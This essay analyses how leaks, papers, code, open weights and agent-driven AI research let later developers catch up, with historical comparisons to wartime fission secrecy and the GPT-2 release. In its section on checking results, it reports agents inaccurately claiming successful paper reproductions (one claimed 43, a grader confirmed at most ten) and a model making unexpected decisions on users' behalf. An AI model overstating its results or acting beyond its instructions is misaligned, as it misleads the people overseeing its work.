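A leak gives later developers material that the original developer meant to keep back, usually without instructions for using it. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, and about a week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released a program that ran the models on an ordinary laptop. That same month, Stanford researchers turned the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. University researchers could get the weights directly from Meta, so Alpaca is better evidence of what weights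 make possible than of what the leak caused. Both projects made a finished model cheaper to run or adapt, but neither came close to matching GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

The second leak was of source code. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published an update of Claude Code, its programming tool, that mistakenly included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the leak at over 512,000 lines, which people had copied more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic took it down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that it was the second such accident, after one in February 2025, and that it did not include the model's weights. The leak exposed the harness, the software around the model that lets it use tools and limits what it may do.

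Nolan noted that competitors might study the code to improve their own products. There is some evidence of imitation. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses, using a circulated copy for Claude Code, and examined how eight of them changed between April and July 2026. OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's terms for hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) word for word, and could import Claude Code users' sessions and settings. OpenHands could now read Claude Code's plugin format. But anyone who uses Claude Code can see most of this, so the rivals may not have needed the leak.

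A harness is also fairly easy to build. The smallest one that Barbaste and colleagues examined has about 100 lines, and its scores on a test of fixing real software bugs are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger. The developers measured these scores themselves, with different models and at different times, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that performance on such tasks depends mostly on the model. The larger harnesses mainly add safety controls, error recovery and ways to limit costs. A developer who copied Anthropic's code would save some engineering work and might get better safety controls, but would still need a model to run in it.

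### Whether large developers gain more from ideas

A paper is open to everyone, but its value may depend on the reader's budget. Economists of AI measure an idea by its compute-equivalent gain, *f*(*C*), defined so that

new method with compute *C* / *f*(*C*) = same performance as old method with compute *C*.

With a gain of 10, a developer gets the old result with a tenth of the compute. Earlier estimates assumed the same gain for every developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether it changes with *C* in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and compared the compute each needed. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient for an easy target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better activation functions, gave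 the same modest benefit at every size.

They then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360 from the innovations since 2012, compared with less than 100 for small models. If this is right, Google's publication of the transformer helped laboratories with large data centres far more than it helped small laboratories, which supports Karpathy's 2018 warning that published advances mainly serve whoever can apply them at scale. But the extrapolation is very long. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so small errors in the measured trend would change the result considerably.

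Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used data on 809 models to estimate how much scores on a broad knowledge test depended on training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Know-how mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers used their compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

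This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found that small developers gain less from new methods. The results differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested network design and the training procedure. Mertens and colleagues' measure of know-how also includes better data, fine-tuning and learning from a stronger model, all of which can help a small model a great deal. An experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 supports this explanation. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models on every combination of public data and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. A small follower may therefore gain more from a good dataset than from a paper on model design.

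The 80–90% figure could also mislead because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out the experiments run before training. A recipe that saved a company half its research budget might hardly show up in their results. Their data also end in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

### What the follower still has to buy

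Compute is the largest remaining cost for a later developer, and it is growing. No release provides computing resources on the scale that OpenAI buys. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, including compute for serving customers.

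The saving in skilled staff is harder to estimate. Published code solves the problems its original developers met on their own machines, but a later developer with different chips or a larger model will meet new ones. In Cottier's study, lack of this sort of experience was the second-largest obstacle, after compute. Anyone can now build these skills by practising on open models, but that takes years and helps careful developers as well.

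Released data also become outdated. Most of the public collections in the podcast's experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, so better filtering can improve them only to a limited extent. A later developer who wants a model to know about recent events, or to practise on new kinds of task, has to find or create the material.

All of this does more to keep later developers from the frontier than from any fixed level of ability. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given standard would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Costs may fall more slowly than that for small developers if Gundlach and colleagues are right. But Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for one modest score had fallen 50-fold in roughly two years. If AI becomes dangerous only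 at the frontier, a careless group without a huge data centre is still far from building dangerous AI, whatever others publish. But if it becomes dangerous at some fixed level, the cost of reaching that level keeps falling after the leaders have passed it, partly because of published recipes.

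## When the released system can do AI research itself

Published papers and code save a follower from repeating work that others have already done. A released model can also do new work. If it programs well enough, a follower who downloads it gets the equivalent of extra research staff, who can help with nearly everything AI development requires except paying for processors.

AI companies already use their own models to help with AI research. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, and that OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to cut its serving costs by 20%. In late July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Sutskever, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. An open-weight release of a capable model gives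 the same kind of labour to developers who may not share the signatories' concern.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a follower downloads a capable model and wants to build a better one. The work might go like this:

1. The follower runs many copies of the model as agents, on its own or rented hardware.
2. The agents read published papers and turn promising methods into code.
3. They try the methods in small experiments, and someone decides which results to believe.
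4. They write training data for the successor, including problems, worked answers and programs that check answers.
5. The follower trains the successor, either from scratch or by training the downloaded model further.
6. If the successor is better at research, it replaces the old model as the worker, and the follower starts again.

Some made-up numbers show how much time this could save. Say a project takes ten months, of which people's work takes six and waiting for experiments to finish takes four. If agents do the people's share *s* times as fast, then

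project time = 6/*s* + 4 months.

Agents that work ten times as fast as people cut the project to 4.6 months. Infinitely fast agents would cut it only to four months, because the computing would still take that long. If the agents work ten times as fast but make poor choices and need 50% more experiments, the project takes 6.6 months.

### Are papers safer to share than code?

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, argued in *Clopen AI* (2016) that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. Doing so requires finding the right hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), and results can change with the computing set-up. She also suggested publishing the code that defines a system's objective but withholding the code that optimises for it, so that outsiders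 could check what the system was meant to pursue without learning how to build it. Both suggestions offer less protection if an AI agent can write the missing code.

PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this ability. An agent receives 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, without the authors' code. It has to write the code and run the experiments, and a grader gives partial credit using checklists that the authors helped write. According to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), the agent has one processor and 24 hours for each paper in the standard setting.

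In the first PaperBench tests, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%, and no model outperformed the machine learning PhDs who tried some of the same papers. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in early 2026. PaperBench also has a lighter version that grades the code without running it, and LLM Stats doesn't specify which version the score is from. If it is from the full test, an open model tripled the first record in about a year.

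*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares papers that come with code to papers that don't. It uses 100 papers from another leading conference, NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it fixes in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent has to get, and a budget of processor time. Four agents, three of them running on open-weight models, attempted every paper. A separate model graded the attempts from logs and saved outputs, and accepted the agents' own verdicts only when the evidence supported them.

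| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's successes |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, though the data are public | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The four agents' pooled success rate was 22% for papers with code and 10% for papers without. For the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 34% and 12%. Krakovna was right that code makes a large difference, and it still does. The comparison is imperfect because each row of the table covers different papers and each agent tried each paper only once. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would raise the success rates in the first two rows.

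Withholding code may still offer little protection. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, and a confirmed success cost $66 counting failures. A follower who badly wants a particular method can afford to try again with a different model or better instructions. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest closed models might well do better. People also reproduce papers without the original code fairly often. One long replication effort, published in 2019 and cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, succeeded with 162 of 255 papers.

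The agents' failures are also somewhat encouraging for a follower, because better instructions might fix the most common one. In 63 of 400 runs, the agents wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent had to turn each claim in a paper into a target and could not finish until it had recorded evidence for every one. It matched all 158 targets in twelve runs, but the runs covered only four papers and differed in how they divided the papers into targets.

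In the largest test so far, described in Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML 2026 papers over 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers but fully reproduced only 266, about 12%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. In physics, the best agent in *PRBench* (2026) scored 34% on 30 reproduction tasks. The agents often understood the method but got the numbers wrong, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish.

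Krakovna's distinction also matters less because most authors release their code. Salunkhe and colleagues found released code for about 77% of the 687 NeurIPS papers they classified. Krakovna's advice is more useful for reports from frontier labs, which often describe a method without publishing the training code. But the quick replications of R1 suggest that others may soon reproduce such a method without that code.

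### Factoring RSA numbers with public code

Agents can also make old public code more useful. One example comes from cryptography. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge.

Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and was then broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the type of processor that AI companies own in bulk, and the computations ran on idle machines.

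The agents took a working public program for factoring numbers and moved it to hardware it had not been built for. They did not need a new factoring method, but the job would normally need a specialist in both the program and the hardware. Krakovna gave differences in hardware as one reason a paper is hard to reproduce.

The computation was still expensive. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the 896-bit run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years. An estimate quoted in a Hacker News thread puts the 862-bit run at 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000 at market prices. At the same price, the larger run would have cost around $900,000. The agents supplied skilled labour, while the computing power came from the employers' data centres.

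A developer deciding whether to publish code should consider that the help it gives others can grow after publication, even if nobody adds anything to it. Someone who released a training library in 2022 could reasonably have thought that only a few experts would be able to adapt it to other chips or much larger models. Agents may since have made that an ordinary task, and the developer can't recall the library.

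Any follower can rent a closed model such as Claude to work on its code, which complicates the case against releasing weights. But the company running a closed model can refuse requests, watch for worrying projects and close accounts, whereas a follower with the weights can work in private and retrain the model to be a better researcher. How much this difference matters depends on how strictly companies police the use of their closed models and how good the open models are.

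### What Kimi K3 can do

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes how an early version of the open model helped build the final one. Late in development, this early version did most of the team's work on kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a processor. Faster kernels allow more training on the same hardware.

Moonshot also had several models work on their own for up to 24 hours to speed up kernels. K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5 and did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the work was on non-Nvidia processors. That ability would be valuable to a follower who can't get the chips the original developers used.

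On tests of machine learning research, K3 was close to the best closed models of the time:

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrain Bench | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| MLS Bench Lite | 48.3 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

In PostTrain Bench, an agent must improve a language model by training it further, roughly the fifth step of the loop on a small scale. Whenever Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the older Opus 4.8 took over, so Fable's score may partly reflect Opus's work. On these tests, a follower who downloaded K3 lost very little performance compared with one who rented the best closed model then available, though closed models have improved since July.

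K3 can also work from papers. Moonshot had it reproduce a set of known relations between the properties of neutron stars. It compared more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in published formulas. This took about two hours, and Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one or two weeks. Moonshot chose this single example, so it is weak evidence of how often K3 succeeds.

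K3 attracted the most notice for designing and checking a chip in a single 48-hour run, using free design software. The chip is meant to run a tiny model built on K3's own architecture, and in simulation it produces more than 8,700 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Willison lists it among the reasons people now take automated AI research more seriously.

The chip shows that an open model can complete a long engineering project, but it does not help a follower who is short of processors. The design uses a 45-nanometre process from around 2008 and exists only in simulation. Even with a much better design, the follower would need a factory to make the chip.

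### Whether users can improve on an open model

In his 2026 essay Alexander took comfort in the idea that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. Cognition, the company behind Devin, has since done so. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), its programming model SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with further training. Moonshot had already trained K3 extensively for programming, yet Cognition still gained five or six points on many benchmarks:

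| | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

Less than two months after K3's weights came out, Cognition had closed most of the gap between K3 and the frontier on the first two tests and passed GPT-6 Astra on the third. Part of the work followed the loop described above. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to strengthen the programs that check answers during training, and trained later versions against the stricter checks.

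The last row shows the limit of this approach. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 improved on K3 by about as many points as in the other rows, but its score was less than half of GPT-6 Astra's. Further training can apparently bring out a lot of latent ability, but some abilities may need a better base model. Cognition is also well funded and has trained several earlier models. Alexander's claim is still roughly right for hobbyists but wrong for a company like Cognition.

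### Compute, judgement and checking

The obstacles to automated AI research currently differ with its scale. In small reproductions, the agents rarely ran out of compute. Salunkhe and colleagues found that failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. For the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6.2% of them and succeeded once in 48 attempts. More processors would not have helped much, because the agents stopped early or ran the wrong experiment.

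Building models takes far more compute. The OpenRSI Index, an early project with partners at several American universities, publishes environments in which agents start from a human team's training recipe and try to beat it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. One run of the index's pre-training task uses 18,432 hours of H100 processor time. At the rate Salunkhe and colleagues used, $2 an hour, a run costs about $37,000, even though the largest model in the task is roughly a thousandth the size of Kimi K3. A university could pay for a few such runs, but having an agent test hundreds of ideas at this scale would cost millions of dollars.

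The AI agents also need hardware. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked processors. A follower with a small cluster may have to choose between running its agents and their experiments.

Judgement is harder to measure. An agent reproducing a paper is given a worthwhile question that someone has already answered. New research starts with neither a chosen question nor a known answer, so the benchmarks probably make agents look better at research than they are. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments but still have people decide which results to trust.

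That caution seems wise because the agents' reports of their own work did not match the grader's findings. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful reproductions, but the grader could confirm at most ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported only 19, while the grader confirmed 27. A follower who believed MiniMax's reports would have built on at least 33 results that the evidence did not support. Factoring results are much easier to check, since anyone can multiply the two primes published in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) and see that they are right.

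Public benchmarks may ease this stall. A test that grades research automatically can also be used for training, as checkable mathematics problems were for R1. Salunkhe and colleagues released their test set, grading rules, full transcripts and the code for running the agents so that others could repeat the measurement as agents improve. The release is useful for that, but a follower could also use it to train a better research agent.

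Unreliable agents might slow down a careless developer, who will usually notice that a training method has failed when the finished model performs poorly. Mistakes about safety may stay hidden for longer. Moonshot warns that K3 can make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises people who need firm limits to write them out. If a hurried developer lets such a model write its successor's training data and safety tests, and nobody checks them, a faulty test could lead the developer to trust a more capable but dangerous system.

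## Would the knowledge have spread anyway?

A release does harm only to the extent that it gives other people something sooner than they would have had it. If a careless developer would have worked out a training method by June without help, publishing it in April costs the world two months. Judging a release therefore means guessing what would have happened without it. That is hard, because a secret can get out in several ways:

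- Independent discovery. Another group works on the same problem and solves it.
- Staff moves. Researchers take what they know to their next employer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, expected this when the scientists went home after the war. As Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes, Groves commissioned a public report on much of the work, so that everyone would know which details were still secret.
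- Theft and accidents. Soviet physicists learned about plutonium bombs from spies in 1943. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after a week.
- Distillation. A developer pays to use a closed model, collects its answers and trains another model on them.
- Inference from the news that something works. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

### How much time withholding buys

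Suppose *k* other groups are working towards a result. Each finds it at an average rate of *r* times a year, and leaks come at an average rate of *l* a year. If these events are independent and equally likely at any moment, the rates add up, and the average time until the first outsider has the result is

1/(*kr* + *l*) years.

With *r* = 0.5, a single rival takes two years on average. More rivals shorten the wait quickly:

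| Rivals | No leaks | One leak every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.2 months |

Stopping leaks can double a company's lead if it has one serious rival. If it has ten, the gain is about a week, so expensive security is hard to justify on these grounds alone.

The formula gives only the time until the first outsider has the result, and that outsider may be a careful company that also keeps quiet. If nothing leaks and all five rivals stay silent, each still needs two years on average, and the slowest needs about 4.6. Withholding then delays a given careless developer by two years on average. If whoever finds the result first publishes it, the average delay is less than five months. How much one company gains by keeping a result secret therefore depends heavily on what the others would do.

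Because of luck, the actual outcome can also be far from the average. With one rival and no leaks, the rival has a 39% chance of finding the result in the first year.

The rate *r* is not constant either, and can jump when someone publishes a related discovery. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Ord counts two physicists who thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before January 1939, when news came that uranium atoms can split. Three more people then had the idea within about a week. That implies the rate rose several hundredfold, though the estimate is rough because the numbers are so small.

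The same example casts doubt on the assumption of independence. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. They were all missing the same insight, and once they had it, several took the next step at about the same time. AI laboratories read the same papers and buy the same chips, so their delays and breakthroughs may well coincide too.

The formula also leaves out how long a rival needs to turn a result into a working system and whether the company will spend its extra months on safety work.

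### Szilard and the fission papers

Physicists tried to withhold dangerous results in 1939 and 1940, and historians can now compare what each side knew. The Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, saw at once that fission might make a bomb possible. In New York he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). On 2 February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that the Americans had not agreed on any.

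By mid-March both the Columbia and French groups had found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers, but the French published theirs in *Nature*. Szilard and his friends kept trying to delay further publication, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases.

Their plan was quite practical. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington with related results promised to cooperate.

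Joliot refused, cabling in early April, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." Weart lists several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle and thought a bomb was far off. He doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and if others published first, his team might lose credit and the money to develop nuclear power. He also thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. An American press report had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had announced the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

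On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it had just offered to keep quiet. Joliot's team had believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, so Joliot badly overestimated *k*. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they also want the credit for publishing. Still, the news of fission was already public, and nobody knows how long the German physicists would have needed to measure the neutrons themselves.

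### The graphite result and the German programme

Szilard had more success in the spring of 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons but absorbs few of them. Fermi and a student had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and the figure was low enough to make graphite a promising choice. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually asked him not to publish.

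In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water instead but never had enough of it. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's value for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Later research makes this much less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe's graphite, the purest that Germany made in bulk, contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, compared with 1.4 for the graphite in the first American reactor. The Americans reached that purity by finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and heating the graphite to drive out other impurities. Germany's imports of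 American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was desperate for coke of any kind.

The Germans also found part of the error themselves. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron. The army's February 1942 review acknowledged that the sample had been impure but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. With Fermi's number, the Germans might have started looking for better graphite a year earlier, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it.

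They might not have noticed it, either. Ord reports that Soviet scientists published a paper on graphite's good properties as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries with the most to gain apparently overlooked it. A paper by Fermi would presumably have had more readers.

The idea of a plutonium bomb is a better test, because Ord gives dates for several countries. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, worked it out in May 1940 and withheld his paper on Szilard's advice. German scientists had the idea by July and the British by early 1941. The Soviet Union got it from spies in 1943. Withholding the paper therefore delayed Germany by at most two months and the Soviet Union by about three years. The Soviet delay may have been shorter, because Soviet scientists might have missed Turner's paper even if he had published it. Two Berkeley physicists published the first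 step towards making plutonium in June 1940, and Soviet scientists didn't notice until the spies' reports prompted them to look.

Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that the campaign failed to persuade Joliot but created physicists' first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. By the summer of 1940, well before the United States entered the war, a committee of American physicists was screening fission papers before publication.

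Secrecy also revealed some information. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. In 1945 Groves's public report accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. The second edition left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the omission that the problem was important.

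Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb could be built at all. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might never work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. A company that sells an AI system can't hide that such a system is possible, because its customers can see what it does.

### Copying GPT-2

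In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the weights of the largest version for fear of misuse. By August two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and released their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that OpenAI's delay relied on such models being difficult to replicate. Analytics India Magazine reported in *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* that training cost about $50,000. Another replication, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, took around a week on a cluster of Google's processors. Its developer published the code, although the first version of the model was weaker than OpenAI's.

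OpenAI released the full weights in November, so withholding them had kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. The delay wasn't longer partly because the secrecy attracted imitators. The Brown students wanted to show that people outside an elite laboratory could build such a model, and they thought releasing theirs would help others prepare for misuse. Nobody would have had that motive if OpenAI had published the weights.

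Replicating GPT-3 took Meta 23 months, probably because it cost over a hundred times as much as the students' model.

High training costs stop others from reproducing a model only for a while. Willison quotes a January 2026 estimate by Karpathy that a model as good as GPT-2, which cost $43,000 to train in 2019, could now be trained for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the necessary money has to wait two and a half years. Openness caused part of this fall, because many of the latest savings came from a public project in which people compete to train a small model faster. The wait would have been longer if everyone had kept such tricks to themselves.

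### Two refutations in two days

In October 2026 two companies reached the same major result about the Exponential Time Hypothesis almost simultaneously. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables. It held that the time needed to solve such a puzzle in the worst case must multiply by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. Many results in computer science depended on it.

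OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and OpenAI had worked independently. The result is useless for solving actual 3-SAT problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's algorithm merely tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result is evidence about the timing of discoveries, and publishing it poses no hazard.

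Under the formula, such a near-tie would be very surprising. If two groups each found results like this at random, once every two years on average, the second would follow the first within ten days only about 1% of the time. A common cause is more likely. Both companies' models probably became good enough at about the same time, and both could draw on the same published mathematics. If OpenAI had kept its proof secret, Anthropic would still have had one.

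One case can't show how often this happens, especially since a tie makes a better news story than a discovery by a single company. Both companies are also at the frontier. A developer whose best model is six months behind might have had to wait about six months to make the same discovery, unless it could rent a better model. The gap between developers' models may therefore be the best available guide to how long a result that AI systems find by themselves will stay secret.

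### The gap between open and closed models

The size of the gap depends on the test:

- Using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to score as well.
- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026 on its own index, which combines many tests.
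- In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- An analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* (2026), found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

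Private tests probably give the more accurate figure, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. A single release can also change the gap considerably. The analysis of 17 tests found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But yaroslavvb found the largest gap, nearly ten months, only a month earlier, with the model that R1 was built on. The two used different tests, but R1's new reasoning ability probably explains much of the difference.

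These figures suggest that keeping weights closed delays the public release of an equally capable model by between three and ten months. In the formula, a gap of four months means that *kr* + *l* is about 3 a year. The gap doesn't show how much of that rate comes from independent work and how much from leaks.

The comparison also understates how far ahead the leading companies are, because it uses models that are already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis with models that were not available to outsiders.

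A more serious problem is that the gap depends on how open the field is now. The developers who are four months behind read published papers, use public code and train on one another's models. Any one company can reasonably argue that its own release makes little difference, because somebody else will publish something similar within months. But if every company accepts this argument, their releases together could make a large difference. A government that restricted all releases of some kind should therefore expect a longer delay than the current gap suggests, provided that developers in other countries also held back such releases.

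### Distillation

A company that keeps its model's weights closed can still give away some of what the model has learned. Another developer can distil the model without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions, discarding the bad answers and training their own model on the rest. This saves the developer much of the cost of writing training examples.

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The US government was then considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of using distillation to steal American research. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it would gain commercially from a crackdown.

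The success of any attempt to keep AI capabilities secret depends partly on how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. If most of their recent progress came from it, *l* is large, and American companies could widen the gap by checking their customers more carefully and closing suspicious accounts. If they would have made most of that progress without it, *kr* is large, and such measures would delay them only a little. The replications of R1 provide some evidence for each possibility. The Berkeley team made DeepSeek's technique work on a small scale without copying another model's answers, but the groups that matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model had trained their models mostly on R1's answers.

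## How a closer race reduces safety work

A developer with a ten-month lead can spend up to ten months on safety tests and repairs and still finish first. Publishing code, weights or methods helps rivals catch up, which leaves less time for this work. Alexander worried in 2015 that a release would let a careless developer win. A closer race could also lead a careful developer to skip its own safety work if it expects to lose otherwise.

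### Pausing, or accepting a slower system

Bostrom described this mechanism in his 2017 paper on openness. If developers all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ only in data and compute, so more of them will be close to the front when someone is about to build superintelligent AI.

Some safety work may have to wait until that late stage, because the right way to control an AI could depend on the details of its final design. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A leader with a ten-month lead can do this work and still finish four months ahead. With a four-month lead, about the average gap between the best closed and open models in early 2026, it would finish two months behind a rival that skips the work.

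*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading and a following country, and defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could halt and still remain ahead. Part of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so faster spread shortens the catch-up time. The model also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. This assumption matters a lot, because if the follower were just as careful, a leader that fell behind would lose money and prestige, but nobody else would be in more danger.

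Having more close rivals also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of being willing to do so, the chance that at least one is willing is 10% with one rival, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Bostrom adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

A leader may also need its lead in order to choose a safer but weaker system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If AI of a given quality became ten times as fast every year (a made-up rate), the safe system would be two years behind the unsafe one, and only a developer with at least a two-year lead could choose it without falling behind. A developer with a four-month lead could accept a system about half as fast. The disadvantage might be temporary, since the leader could use the time to find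 a control method that slows the system less, or to get other developers to agree not to launch unsafe systems.

All this applies mainly to releases near the end of the race. As Bostrom points out, whatever a laboratory publishes many years earlier will probably have spread by then anyway.

### A model of the race

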